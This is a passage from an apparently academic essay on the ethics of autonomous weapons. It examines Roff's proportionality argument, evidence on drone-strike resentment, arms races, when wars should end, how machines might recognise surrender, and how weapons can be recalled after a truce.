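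Roff applies the rule to two decision trees. In the one-round version, State A makes its threat, and State D either responds with autonomous weapons or capitulates. Fighting looks attractive because State D loses nobody and nearly all the harm falls on the people responsible for the aggression. Roff calls this choice "seductive" but thinks it is misleading, because the one-round version leaves out what State A does next. In the two-round version, State D's machines prove insufficient, and it must then choose between sending soldiers and capitulating. A state deciding whether to go to war has to consider that later choice from the start. Roff argues that it cannot justify the war unless the justification holds with the second round included.

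She puts this into a formula. With her notation slightly simplified, the proportionality of a war over N rounds is:

P = (b₁ − h₁) + (b₂ − h₂) + … + (b_N − h_N), and the war is proportionate only if P ≥ 0.

Here b₁ stands for the relevant goods of round one, h₁ for all its harms, and so on for each later round. The rounds are linked, because how State D fought in round one affects both the goods it can gain in round two and the harms of that round.

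The numbers in this example are invented, because there is no unit for measuring these goods and harms. Suppose that in round one State D's machines recover half the province, which counts as 60 units of relevant goods, and do 40 units of harm, mostly to State A's soldiers and nearby civilians. The attacks enrage State A's public, and its government breaks off talks and sends in reserves. State D then has to send soldiers to recover the rest. This second round adds 30 units of relevant goods but does 70 units of harm, including State D's own dead and the harm from an arms race among its neighbours.

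| Invented figures | Relevant goods | All harms | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| Round two | 30 | 70 | −40 |
| Whole war | 90 | 110 | −20 |

A government that looked only at round one would think the war proportionate, but the total is below zero.

However, State D cannot be certain that there will be a second round, and Hurka holds that any plausible version of the test must account for probabilities. If the chance of a second round is p, the expected balance in the example is 20 − 40p, which is negative only when p is more than one half. Roff's conclusion therefore requires the second round to be fairly likely as well as harmful. State D might also stop after round one and keep half the province, although stopping would not undo any hatred State D had already caused.

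The threshold of zero is also open to dispute. Hurka quotes the philosopher Douglas Lackey, who would count a war as proportionate unless it does "a great deal more harm than good", and on that view a total of −20 might be acceptable. In a later essay, *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka leans towards a stricter test, giving more weight to the harms an act directly causes than to its benefits. He doubts that anyone can apply such conditions mechanically, and Roff agrees.

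The formula is best understood as a list of what a government should consider, and it is hard to fault as a list. But nothing in it is specific to autonomous weapons. A state that planned to fight with conscripts or cruise missiles would have to make the same calculation. Autonomous weapons affect the result only because Roff predicts that, in the later rounds, they would start an arms race and make the enemy less willing to negotiate. She admits that her arguments are "conjectural", but thinks there is enough evidence to support them provisionally.

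### Resentment and the chance of a settlement

Roff thinks that even a defensive use of autonomous weapons would signal to State A's people that "their lives are not worth sending a human combatant to fight". They would feel insulted as well as injured, and in her view this kind of enmity makes both sides see any gain for one as a loss for the other. Such wars tend to end in total defeat or surrender. Her main evidence is the American drone campaigns in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where the targets' allies portrayed the drones as cowardly and armed groups used them to recruit. Roff expects a stronger reaction to autonomous weapons, because drones still need crews and nearby bases, and autonomous weapons might remove even those people from the area.

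Roff also cites figures on how wars end. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev counted 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67, or just under two thirds, ended in a negotiated settlement. By contrast, the political scientist I. William Zartman found that about two thirds of civil wars ended in surrender or destruction. Roff reasons that the hatred provoked by machines would make a war between states more like a civil war.

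Slantchev's count helps show what State D stands to lose, because wars like the one it is considering usually end through negotiation. But the count does not show that hatred prevents settlements. To do so, it would have to separate the more bitter wars from the less bitter ones and allow for the other ways in which civil wars differ from wars between states, such as the need for one side to disarm and live under the other's government. Egypt and Israel negotiated a peace treaty in 1979 after fighting four wars in twenty-five years, so intense hostility between states does not always prevent a settlement, although it may well delay one.

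The drone evidence is more direct. Roff relies on *Living Under Drones*, a 2012 report by human rights clinics at Stanford and New York University. The report drew on more than 130 interviews, many with survivors, witnesses and relatives of people killed in Pakistan's tribal areas. Interviewees described drones circling overhead for hours. Some people had stopped going to funerals and meetings, kept children home from school, or hesitated to help the wounded in case a second missile followed. The report also cited a national poll in which 74 per cent of Pakistanis called the United States an enemy.

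The interviews are good evidence of fear and anger among people who lived under the strikes, but much weaker evidence of how common those feelings were, because a legal group that represented victims helped find many of the interviewees. The poll covered all of Pakistan, where people had several reasons to be angry. In November 2011 American helicopters and aircraft, with crews on board, had killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at a border post. Pakistan closed NATO's supply routes into Afghanistan and did not reopen them until the following July, after the American secretary of state said she was sorry.

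Aqil Shah, a political scientist, found very different results in *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?* (2018). He interviewed well over a hundred adults from North Waziristan, the district that the drones hit most often, and a large majority supported the strikes. Many preferred them to the Pakistani army's own offensives, which did more damage to homes and civilians. He found no evidence that the strikes significantly increased militant recruitment. He attributed recruitment to political and economic grievances, abuses by the Pakistani state, and militants who forced young men to join. Shah's sample was not random either, and people whom the militants had terrorised had their own reasons to welcome attacks on them.

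Roff needs to show that an attack by a machine causes more resentment than a similar attack by people, and evidence that drone strikes cause resentment cannot establish that. Shah's interviews are especially relevant because some respondents had lived through both drone strikes and a ground offensive. These respondents resented the offensive more. People operated the weapons in both cases, so the interviews do not settle the matter for autonomous weapons, but they suggest that the amount of destruction may matter more than whether the attacker runs any risk.

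The Kosovo war of 1999 is in some respects a closer comparison than Pakistan, because the enemy was a state whose government could sign an agreement. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days and lost nobody in combat. According to Blanchard and Taddeo, critics objected that flying at high altitude protected NATO's forces by placing too much of the risk on civilians. This looks like the kind of one-sided killing that Roff expects to make settlement unlikely, and many Serbs still resent it. Yet the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, accepted terms in June, though Russia's diplomacy and the possibility of a ground invasion probably helped to persuade him. So a government can agree to stop fighting even while its people remain furious.

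*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Support fell as the uses became more lethal and more automated, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less likely to accept this use, but the objection was much more weakly associated with views of military AI as a whole. Support was higher among respondents who thought AI generally beneficial and among those with hawkish views on foreign policy.

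Experiments suggest that this unease is real but can change. In the American experiment described in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone people believed autonomous weapons to be compared with human-operated ones. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and two colleagues later ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects on opinion in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, predicted that people would be less inclined to use such weapons, but the results of their randomised experiment tended in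 the opposite direction.

None of these surveys asked people under attack, whose reactions Roff's argument is about. A respondent in Ohio or Bavaria usually imagines that their own side has the weapon. The findings on error are still relevant, because if much of the dislike of autonomous weapons comes from a belief that they make mistakes, an accurate force might provoke less anger than Roff expects. But State A's people would judge its accuracy by their neighbours' deaths and by what their own government told them about those deaths, not by test results.

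Phillips replies to Roff that every kind of asymmetry breeds resentment. An army with more troops, better ground, cleverer tactics or newer technology will anger an enemy that lacks them, but nobody thinks this makes it wrong to have an advantage. He adds that many modern wars set governments against armed groups, where the imbalance is already so great that autonomous weapons might add little to the hatred. And if State D's cause is just, he sees no need for it to worry so much about what its opponent thinks.

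His point about asymmetry weakens the claim that machines are a special case, but they could still add to the difficulty of reaching a settlement, and State A and State D may be fairly evenly matched. His point about justice is weaker, because Roff is predicting what State A will do, and its people can refuse a settlement whether or not their anger is reasonable. Phillips accepts that a state has reason to avoid any means that makes its just cause harder to achieve. He also quotes MacIntosh's advice to fight by rules "that won't be found outrageous", because outrage brings new enemies into the war.

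Roff also leaves out a possible benefit on State D's side. If machines do the fighting, State D's people have fewer dead relatives to avenge and may accept terms they would otherwise reject. A government that might insist on reparations or a strip of State A's land after losing 5,000 soldiers might settle for the old border if it had lost machines instead. This too is conjecture, but it is as plausible as Roff's prediction about State A, and it suggests that autonomous weapons could make a settlement easier to reach.

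### Arms races and easier wars

Roff also predicts that one state's use of autonomous weapons would lead others to acquire them. War would become easier to start as they spread, so the weapons that kept State D's soldiers safe in this war might lead to more people fighting in later ones. She includes all this in State D's calculation because harms of every kind count.

Hurka's own paper creates a difficulty for her. He imagines a country that defends itself against its eastern neighbour, knowing that its success will encourage its western neighbour to arm. This alarms a state further west, and those two states enter an arms race that ends in war. That war is the right kind of harm to count, but Hurka doubts that it should weigh heavily or take away the country's right to defend itself. Many people would say that those who start the later war are responsible for it.

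Hurka does not think this settles how to count harms that pass through other people's choices. He argues that if another person's wrongful choice always removed one's own responsibility, proportionality would hardly restrict anything, because an enemy who resists a just war always acts wrongly. NATO would then have been permitted to fight for Czechoslovakia in 1968 without regard to the nuclear war that the Soviet Union might have started. He considers several intermediate views and leaves the question open. His example also differs from Roff's, because his neighbours react to self-defence itself and Roff's react to the choice of a particular weapon. If State D could defend the province well enough without autonomous weapons, its right of self-defence gives it less of an excuse for starting an arms race in them.

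Phillips replies to her that states that respect the condition of last resort will not fight more often just because fighting has become cheaper. He also suggests that an impartial machine might notice diplomatic alternatives that people miss. For states that ignore the condition, he assumes that only large, stable democracies can develop such weapons and that their bureaucracies will prevent rash use. This was questionable in 2021 and looks worse after the Russian drone attack on Zaporizhzhia, which required a small commercial computer and not a large democracy's bureaucracy.

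Blanchard and Taddeo reject the claim that autonomous weapons would increase the amount of war. They argue that nobody can calculate this, because the length and severity of each war affect the next. They rely on Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which answers the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke's claim that fighting without restraint is kinder because it ends a war sooner. Walzer replied that this might be true of one war, but over a series of wars the enemy will learn to fight the same way, and no general rule determines whether the wars will then be longer or shorter. Blanchard and Taddeo add that new weapons change what war is, so counts of wars before and after their arrival may not be comparable.

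Blanchard and Taddeo's objection is a good one against confident forecasts, but it also applies to the weapons' defenders. If nobody can add up the total harm of future wars, defenders cannot claim that precise machines will reduce it. Nor does the precision of the weapons show that a war is proportionate. The objection has less force against Roff's account of a single war, because State D has to make some forecast before it fights, and governments have at least some evidence about a particular enemy.

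In discussing last resort, Blanchard and Taddeo consider two critics who worry that the weapons will make wars politically easier to start. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, argues that leaders hesitate when they expect their own soldiers to come home in body bags. Peter Asaro, a philosopher, fears that robotic soldiers will make it easier to lead an unwilling democracy into war. Blanchard and Taddeo reply that last resort is a duty of political leaders. They say a leader who starts a war without trying the alternatives acts unjustly whatever weapons are available, and whether leaders will respect the duty is an empirical matter. Their account of the principle is correct, but a parliament deciding whether to buy the weapons also has to ask whether leaders will respect it. If the parliament expects its successors to neglect diplomacy once war loses no votes, it has a reason for restraint, because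 that neglect would be wrong under the principle of last resort.

Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, doubts that fear of casualties restrains states as much as these critics suppose. The United States could bomb most Caribbean countries into surrender and lose almost nobody, but the political, economic and moral consequences deter it. Governments that ignore those consequences tend to ignore their own dead as well, and he gives Russia's losses in Ukraine as an example. He also argues that the same objection would apply to body armour and field hospitals, which reduce casualties too, yet hardly anyone wants to ban them for making war more tolerable.

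Wood then argues that some wars ought to be more likely. In 1994, at least 500,000 people died in about 100 days in the Rwandan genocide. Outside governments stayed away, and Wood blames this largely on the deaths of nineteen American servicemen in Somalia the year before. He thinks governments might have intervened if they could have sent machines instead of soldiers. This example is in some tension with his Caribbean one. Together, they suggest that the prospect of casualties discourages humanitarian wars but makes little difference to wars of conquest, which other deterrents already prevent. That might be true of the United States, but a government that could intervene without losing anyone might also find it easier to do so on bad intelligence or for reasons that only look humanitarian.

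Wood also proposes uses of autonomous weapons that stop short of war, such as outside states giving them to a country under attack. He points out that NATO's members armed Ukraine but did not send troops, because they feared Russia would escalate. Autonomous weapons could do some of what those troops would have done, and he thinks Russia would be unlikely to treat simple ones as a foreign army. His examples are modest, such as a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile that picks out a vehicle after a soldier fires it in the right direction.

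The threatened country could also place the weapons inside its own border and publish the rules they would follow. Wood imagines Ukraine announcing that its machines would attack any enemy force more than twenty kilometres inside its territory, and that no one could override them. He compares this to a clearly marked minefield. An aggressor could no longer exploit the defender's fear of escalation, because it would know that the machines would attack if it advanced that far.

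If this deterred State A, there would be no war, and so no resentment to prevent a settlement. Roff's trees leave out this possibility because they begin after the threat. But the plan works by giving up human intervention, which would be harmful if deterrence failed. The twenty-kilometre margin protects a lost patrol, but it would not help State A's troops if they were already forty kilometres inside the border when their government agreed to a truce. Machines that nobody could override would keep attacking them as they withdrew. Wood mentions a war game at RAND, an American research institute, in which one side fired a missile as a demonstration and the other side's automated defences struck back at once. This did not lead to escalation in the game, but he accepts that such a response easily could.

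### Surrender, or the same war with soldiers

Roff concludes that State D must be willing to risk its people's lives as a first step. She knows this sounds perverse, since it asks a state to accept deaths it could avoid, but she replies that the objection takes too short-term a view of the war. Whether her reply works depends on what she compares the machine war with, and she seems to use two different comparisons.

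McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense*, judges whether a defensive act is proportionate by comparing it with submitting to the attack, and whether it is necessary by comparing it with other ways of preventing the same harm, including negotiation and retreat. The victim has to submit if a defence is disproportionate and no better means exists, but if the defence is merely unnecessary, the victim has another means and should use it. David Mellow, in *Counterfactuals and the Proportionality Criterion* (2006), argues that the comparison for proportionality also needs moral qualifications, so that a government can't justify a war by pointing to something terrible it would otherwise have done.

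Roff describes her test as one of proportionality, and in both of her trees the alternative to fighting is capitulation, so fighting with autonomous weapons is wrong only if it does more harm than surrender would. Surrender would do serious harm, because State D would lose the province and, as Hurka notes, giving in to aggression tends to encourage more of it. Resentment and an arms race would have to be very harmful to outweigh this. If they did, State D would have to submit unless it had some other acceptable means of defence, and Roff has not shown that a war with soldiers would be one.

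Her reasons fit the other comparison, between machines and soldiers, much better. She objects that machines insult the enemy in a way that soldiers do not, and that they start an arms race of their own. Both are reasons to prefer soldiers, so they concern necessity. More hypothetical totals, each measured against surrender, show how the answers can vary.

| War with machines | War with soldiers | What State D may do |
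|---|---|---|
| −20 | +10 | Fight, but only with soldiers |
| −20 | −50 | Neither, so it must submit |
| +10 | −5 | Fight, but only with machines |
| +10 | +30 | Both are proportionate, but it should prefer soldiers |

Roff's conclusion holds in the first row and, less dramatically, in the last. In the first row, using soldiers improves the total by 30 even though some of them die. If those deaths count as a harm of 25, the better prospects of peace and the smaller arms race must be worth 55. The drone interviews and surveys give no reason to expect an effect that large. The third row describes the case that defenders of autonomous weapons have in mind, which Roff's paper does not rule out. In that case, machines make it permissible to resist an aggressor that State D could otherwise defeat only with an unacceptable loss of life.

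A weaker version of her claim is more convincing. State D should choose a method that leaves State A readier to make peace if it achieves the same result with little extra burden. Hurka similarly writes that a state sometimes has to accept more casualties of its own to protect enemy civilians, but that nobody can require it to sacrifice hundreds of soldiers to save a few civilians. It would be strange to demand a greater sacrifice for the sake of the enemy's feelings, unless those feelings would prolong the war and lead to more deaths than the sacrifice itself.

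State D is also unlikely to face such a stark choice. Roff admits that a defence without soldiers is improbable in the near term and uses it as a thought experiment. In a mixed force, machines might hold the river crossings while soldiers entered the towns, took prisoners and dealt with the inhabitants. State A's people would then have less reason to think State D was unwilling to risk its own people to fight them, and State D would still lose fewer soldiers than in a war without machines.

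## Could an autonomous force recognise when the war should stop?

Suppose State D fights with a mixed force of this kind, and after three months State A offers to withdraw from two thirds of the province. State D's machines can still find lawful targets, and the rules on individual attacks give them no reason to stop. The decision to accept the offer concerns the whole war and depends partly on whether State A will keep its word.

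### Why stopping needs its own judgement

The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf, in *Jus ex Bello* (2008), argued that just war theory had largely overlooked this question, and his title gave the subject its name. In his view, the reasons that justified starting a war do not settle whether to continue it. A war with good prospects can go wrong through bad luck, and a war that began without a just cause can acquire one, for instance if the army now protects people who would be in danger of massacre if it left.

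Moellendorf holds that a state may continue a war only if the war still has a just cause, is likely to succeed, and will do enough good to be worth the harm, and if no diplomatic remedy is available. The diplomatic condition replaces last resort, since a state already at war cannot go back and try diplomacy first. It requires a government to try to create diplomatic openings when the time seems right, not just wait for an offer.

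The philosopher Seth Lazar objected that the only question is whether fighting is justified, and that people must ask it constantly. In *Ending Wars*, Moellendorf (2015) replies that starting a war and continuing it happen in different circumstances, so one can be justified when the other is not. The disagreement makes little practical difference for an autonomous force, because on either view an order to fight can be right when it is given and wrong a few months later.

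By June many people have died, and State D's government may be tempted to treat their deaths as a reason to go on. Moellendorf writes out the ordinary reasoning about costs already incurred. With his notation simplified, let B be the benefit of finishing, S the costs so far and R the costs that remain. Finishing is better than stopping if:

B − S − R > −S

The costs so far appear on both sides and cancel, leaving B > R. On this reasoning, the deaths so far give State D no reason either to continue or to stop.

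Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning should apply to decisions about killing. In *Proportionality and Time*, McMahan (2015) imagines a just cause that could justify 1,000 civilian deaths as a side effect. The war has already killed that many civilians, but reliable evidence now shows that it could achieve the cause with at most 500 more civilian deaths. Under what he calls the Quota View, the just side has used up its allowance and must stop. McMahan finds this view intuitively attractive but rejects it, holding that in general only future harms count. As a possible exception, he allows that achieving the cause might partly redeem the sacrifices people have made for it. This would be an additional good, though he thinks it has limited practical significance.

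Moellendorf objects that counting only future harms would permit a war with no limit on its total harm. Each new estimate may be that another 500 deaths will bring victory, and each may be wrong. He therefore counts the deaths already suffered as a reason against continuing the war.

The two views can be compared by applying invented numbers to State D's case, counting only the deaths of civilians and State D's own soldiers. Before the war, State D's government judged that recovering the whole province could justify at most 3,000 such deaths, and it values each part in proportion to its size. After three months, 2,400 people have died and State D holds half the province. Its staffs estimate that fighting on would kill another 900 people. There is a 70 per cent chance of recovering everything and a 30 per cent chance of ending where the armies now stand, so the expected value of the outcome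 is 0.7 × 3,000 + 0.3 × 1,500 = 2,550.

| State D's choice | Expected value of the territory | Further deaths | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop along the present line | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Fight on | 2,550 | 900 | 1,650 |
| Accept State A's offer | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

Without the offer, McMahan's view allows State D to fight on, because 1,650 is slightly better than 1,500. Moellendorf's view requires it to stop, because the war would kill 3,300 people for a cause worth 3,000. Once State A has made its offer, both views favour accepting it, since fighting on would gain another 550 but lose 900 lives. The offer changes the answer even if nothing has changed on the battlefield, so a force that monitored only the battlefield would keep fighting.

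A computer can do this arithmetic easily, but the inputs are harder to supply. For example, if State A has begun expelling people from the last third, abandoning it would be much worse, and State D has a new just cause to consider. The limit of 3,000 also depends on a moral judgement. *Two Conceptions of the Proportionality Budget for Jus Ex Bello* (Moellendorf, 2023) describes two ways to set such a limit. One is to balance the goods and harms impersonally. The other is to find a principle that someone could justify to the people who might suffer and die, which Moellendorf argues permits less harm. Somebody has to choose between these methods before a program can apply either.

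Accepting the offer would also leave State D with less than it is owed. Moellendorf quotes the sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who thought that a prince with a right to a province should give it up if recovering it would devastate several cities or lead to further wars. People still disagree about how much a state should give up for peace, and *Jus ex Bello and the Continued Justice of Ukraine's Fight against Russia* rejects an argument that Ukraine should make concessions.

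### When a war costs one side little

Lisa Tragbar, in *The Challenge of Autonomous Weapons for War Termination* (2025), argues that autonomous weapons challenge Moellendorf's account of when to stop. If the weapons were precise enough to keep moral costs low, which she grants for the sake of argument, those costs would no longer determine when the war ended. The war would become a technological contest of attrition, and its length would depend on whether the parties could obtain and afford more weapons. Perhaps only rich states could fight such "clean" wars.

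This is worrying because, on the invented numbers, if State D's machines caused 20 deaths a month, the war could last twelve and a half years before it used up an allowance of 3,000. On McMahan's view, even that limit would not apply as long as each further stretch of fighting was expected to do more good than harm.

However, proportionality is only one of Moellendorf's conditions. A war that has been deadlocked for years fails the test of likely success, even if it kills few people. A state also may not kill unnecessarily, even within the limit that proportionality sets. In *Ending Wars*, Moellendorf imagines a war that is half over and has caused only a fifth of the killing that proportionality would permit. If the second half need not be harder than the first, a strategy that caused the remaining four fifths would involve unnecessary killing.

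Tragbar also draws too sharp a contrast between moral and economic costs. Moellendorf's 2008 article argues that a state has moral reason to consider what else it could do with the money and diplomatic effort a war consumes, such as relieving poverty. State A's soldiers would also keep dying in State D's clean war, and their deaths matter morally even if the law permits State D to kill them.

Tragbar's argument is more convincing as a claim about politics. A government that loses no soldiers has less reason to ask whether Moellendorf's conditions still hold. In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), the political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as casualties mounted. This finding gives Tragbar's argument some support, although Wood's example of Russia in Ukraine counts against it.

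Steele and Heinze, in *From Smart to Autonomous Weapons*, worry about wars that have no official end. A state can use armed drones quietly, anywhere and at any time, against people it identifies one by one. They argue that if nobody declares the war over, it becomes difficult to connect the fighting with the intention that originally justified it. State D went to war to regain a province. If its machines are still killing militia members inside State A ten years later, it is hard to say that the killing is for the sake of the province.

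The evidence on this point comes mainly from America's campaign with drones flown by people, which was open-ended partly because of a political decision. In September 2001 Congress authorised force against those responsible for that month's attacks, without setting an end date. Autonomous weapons could make such a decision easier to leave in place, because no government would have to explain another year's deployment to soldiers' families. Whether a force can recognise when to stop also depends on its instructions. An order to retake a province implies an end point, but an order to attack members of a militia may not, because new people can keep joining.

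### What the two sides have to learn

The bargaining theory of war starts from the fact that fighting destroys things both sides want, so some settlement should leave both better off than fighting to the same result. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why they may still fail to agree. Each side knows things about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate, and each may be unable to trust the other to keep a bargain.

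Suppose the province is worth 100 to each side, and each would lose 15 by fighting to the end. State D thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning everything, so it will not settle for less than 80 − 15 = 65. State A thinks State D's chance is only 40 per cent. It expects to get 60 − 15 = 45 by fighting, so it will concede at most 55, and no settlement will satisfy both states.

After three months of fighting, State D has lowered its estimate to 70 per cent and State A has raised its own to 55. State D will now accept 55 or more, and State A will concede up to 70. An offer of two thirds falls within that range.

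Branislav Slantchev, whose figures on how wars end Roff used, developed this idea in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003). In his model, the two sides settle once their beliefs are close enough, which can happen well before either is defeated. They learn from battles, whose results are hard to fake, but they learn more from each other's offers and refusals, even though both sides can manipulate these.

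Machines could help with some of this learning. The Lieber Institute's *Technology, Humanity, and the End of War* (2021) points out that both sides may believe they are succeeding in an area where they have reached a stalemate. It suggests using drones and software to give them a shared picture of the facts, and later to verify a ceasefire. It also says that answering "when should we end the war?" is beyond AI's actual ability. AI has improved greatly since 2021, but better information about the battlefield would still leave out much of what matters in deciding when to stop.

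Negotiators in the Korean War began armistice talks in July 1951 and signed an agreement two years later. The front hardly moved in that time. For more than a year, the main obstacle was whether to send home prisoners who did not want to go. Both sides were still fighting bloody battles over hills in the final weeks. A system that judged the prospects of peace from the fighting alone would have missed the dispute over prisoners.

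Autonomous weapons might also make it harder for State A to judge State D's strength and its willingness to take losses. State A can count State D's tanks but not judge the quality of its software, which State D has good reason to keep secret. And State D's willingness to lose machines reveals little about how many soldiers it would sacrifice if the machines ran out. This is speculative, but it gives some reason to expect the two states' beliefs to converge more slowly, even without the resentment that Roff thinks would impede negotiations.

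### Promises between enemies

State A's offer is worth 2,000 only if State A keeps its word. It might instead use the truce to strengthen its defences and leave State D with a position worth 1,200. If q is the chance that State A complies, accepting is worth 2,000q + 1,200(1 − q). That exceeds the 1,650 from fighting on only if q is above about 0.56. State D therefore has to judge whether State A's government means what it says and can make its army obey. Software could help by examining State A's past conduct, but the offer may come from a new government, or from a minister who lacks the cabinet's approval.

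State A has to trust State D as well. Defenders of autonomous weapons can reasonably argue that a machine programmed to stay behind a line will not open fire out of fear or revenge. Human troops often break ceasefires. In eastern Ukraine, monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe recorded more than 400,000 violations in 2017. Some of that firing was probably unplanned, and a force of reliable machines might have avoided it.

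Deliberate violations are a different problem, and central to Fearon's worry about trust. State D could reprogram its machines overnight, whereas moving a division back to the front takes longer and is easier to see. State A's inspectors could not examine the code without learning how to defeat the machines, and could not be sure that the machines would keep running the version they had seen. State D could bind itself by using machines that nobody can override, as Wood proposes, but then it could not correct their mistakes.

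Promises are more credible when each side can see that the other is complying. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna studied ceasefires between states since 1946 and found that peace lasted longer under agreements with stronger provisions, such as demilitarised zones and peacekeepers. State D could offer a similar provision by moving its weapons to a depot under foreign guard. Weapons have been part of a peace agreement before. The Paris agreement of January 1973 required the United States to remove or disable the mines it had laid in North Vietnam's ports in 1972. In April it suspended the work to put pressure on North Vietnam, which it accused of breaking the agreement. People had to make the promise to clear the mines and decide how to use it.

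Moellendorf draws on the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius to explain why promises to an enemy are binding. A commander may mislead the enemy with a false story but not with a false promise, because a promise gives the other side a right, and nobody could negotiate peace if such promises meant nothing. State D would therefore have to forbid its machines to feign a truce, even if they were free to feign an attack. *Ending war short of victory?* (2015) gives a related reason to value agreements between enemies. If only a clear and lasting victory could justify the suffering of war, each side would have reason to fight until it had annihilated the other, so the paper appeals to a social contract to justify stopping earlier.

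### Surrender to a machine

A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) assumes that an autonomous weapon can tell military targets from civilian ones and asks whether it could also recognise surrender. Signals of surrender vary between armies and situations, so he thinks the weapon would have to recognise intentions. A surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting, to submit to the enemy, and to make this so clear that failing to notice would be unreasonable.

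Soldiers sometimes fake surrender, which is a form of perfidy, the abuse of an enemy's respect for the laws of war. If a weapon accepted every apparent surrender, soldiers could raise their hands until it had gone and then resume fighting, but if it ignored the signal after one such trick, it might kill people who were really surrendering. Sparrow accepts that machines might eventually solve this problem, since people can, but in 2015 he expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades.

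Part of Sparrow's argument is out of date. He wrote that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects in natural conditions, but software that detects raised hands in clear footage is now common. Smoke, darkness and deceit still make the task harder, as they do for people.

A natural reply is to compare machines with real soldiers, as Trabucco's *Beyond the Ban* does for compliance with the laws of war in general. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) acknowledges that current autonomous weapons are limited but defends them as a step towards less brutal warfare. People are an imperfect standard. In Iraq in 2007, an American helicopter crew reported that two men on the ground wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that the men could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them.

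Sparrow compares machines with human soldiers but does not settle how well a machine must recognise surrender. The standard might be how well soldiers actually do, how well they do when they take every reasonable precaution, or near perfection. Anyone concerned only with reducing the harm of war should accept the first standard, because a machine that exceeded it would save lives. Those who think a surrendering soldier has a right not to be attacked have reason to demand more.

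Sparrow also considers several ways around the problem of recognising surrender. Requiring a person to approve each attack would make the weapon slower and dependent on a radio link. Electronic surrender beacons might suit ships and tanks, but militias would probably not carry them, and a soldier who lost his could not surrender. Sparrow prefers to restrict the weapons to kinds of combat where surrender is easier to recognise or seldom arises. Tank crews, for example, usually surrender by turning the gun backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out.

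Soldiers have already surrendered to drones, but people were operating those drones. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island signalled surrender to a small American reconnaissance drone, which they associated with naval gunfire. Ukraine published instructions for surrendering to drones in 2022. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut, Ruslan Anitin, gestured to a Ukrainian drone to spare him. Its operators dropped a note telling him to follow, and he walked behind a drone to Ukrainian lines.

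In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that it had taken prisoners in the Kharkiv region using only ground robots and drones. By its account, one robot exploded at a Russian position, and the survivors held up a cardboard sign when another approached. Operators controlled the machines remotely, so people could watch the footage and decide how to respond. The surrender therefore provides little evidence about how a weapon would respond if nobody were watching.

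The prisoners in Ukraine also had somewhere to go. Sparrow notes that soldiers might surrender to a machine because they know it cannot take them into custody. He thinks they could rightly rejoin the fighting if no troops arrived to take them prisoner within a reasonable time. But an army that expected this might start treating every surrender to a machine as a trick.

Larger surrenders depend less on recognising a signal and more on what the two sides have agreed. In May 2022, the Ukrainian soldiers at the Azovstal steelworks came out to surrender over several days, on orders from their superiors and after negotiations about the wounded. A machine outside might have identified each unarmed soldier correctly, but it would also have needed information that an agreement covered the armed soldiers still inside.

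A state's surrender can be ambiguous even to the government receiving it. On 10 August 1945, Japan offered to accept the Allied terms provided that the emperor kept his prerogatives. American leaders had to decide whether to treat this as a surrender, a refusal or an opening bid. That depended partly on what they were willing to accept, which they had to decide for themselves. They sent back a carefully worded reply about the emperor's authority, and Japan accepted on 14 August.

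### Calling the weapons back

Once State D accepts the offer, its weapons have to stop. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash", such as a torpedo, from weapons on a "long leash", such as an unmanned submarine that hunts across a wide area for months. A torpedo may run for as long as forty minutes, and if it hits a ship that surrendered in that time, he considers this a tragedy but not a crime. With the submarine, nobody has checked whether the ship it finds has surrendered, and Sparrow says he is undecided about such weapons. After a truce, the same problem applies to every target at once.

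Armies can arrange for weapons to stop in several ways.

| Arrangement | Must a person act when the truce begins? | What someone has to decide beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Recall order | Yes, and the order has to get through | Who may issue it |
| Expiry time | No, but attacks may continue until then | How long the instructions will remain sound |
| Shutdown when communications fail | Yes, unless the link has already failed | That silence should mean stop |
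| Response to an agreed ceasefire signal | Yes, someone has to send the signal | Which signals to trust |

A recall order keeps the decision with people, but it needs a working communications link. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that users of existing defensive systems are in the same place as the weapon and can switch it off if circumstances change. Nobody could have remotely switched off the Russian drone that attacked Zaporizhzhia, because it had no antenna. Jamming is also one of the main reasons for making weapons autonomous, so the link may be unavailable when State D needs it.

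An expiry time can disable a weapon that has no communications link. The Hague Convention of 1907 requires drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. It allows for some failures, but at least 90 per cent of the mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

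Shutting down when communications fail is safer for civilians, but it lets State A disarm State D's force by jamming its communications. It would also be a poor rule for missile defence, because losing the link could leave a town unprotected. The American directive on autonomous weapons is a compromise that requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or seek further instructions from an operator.

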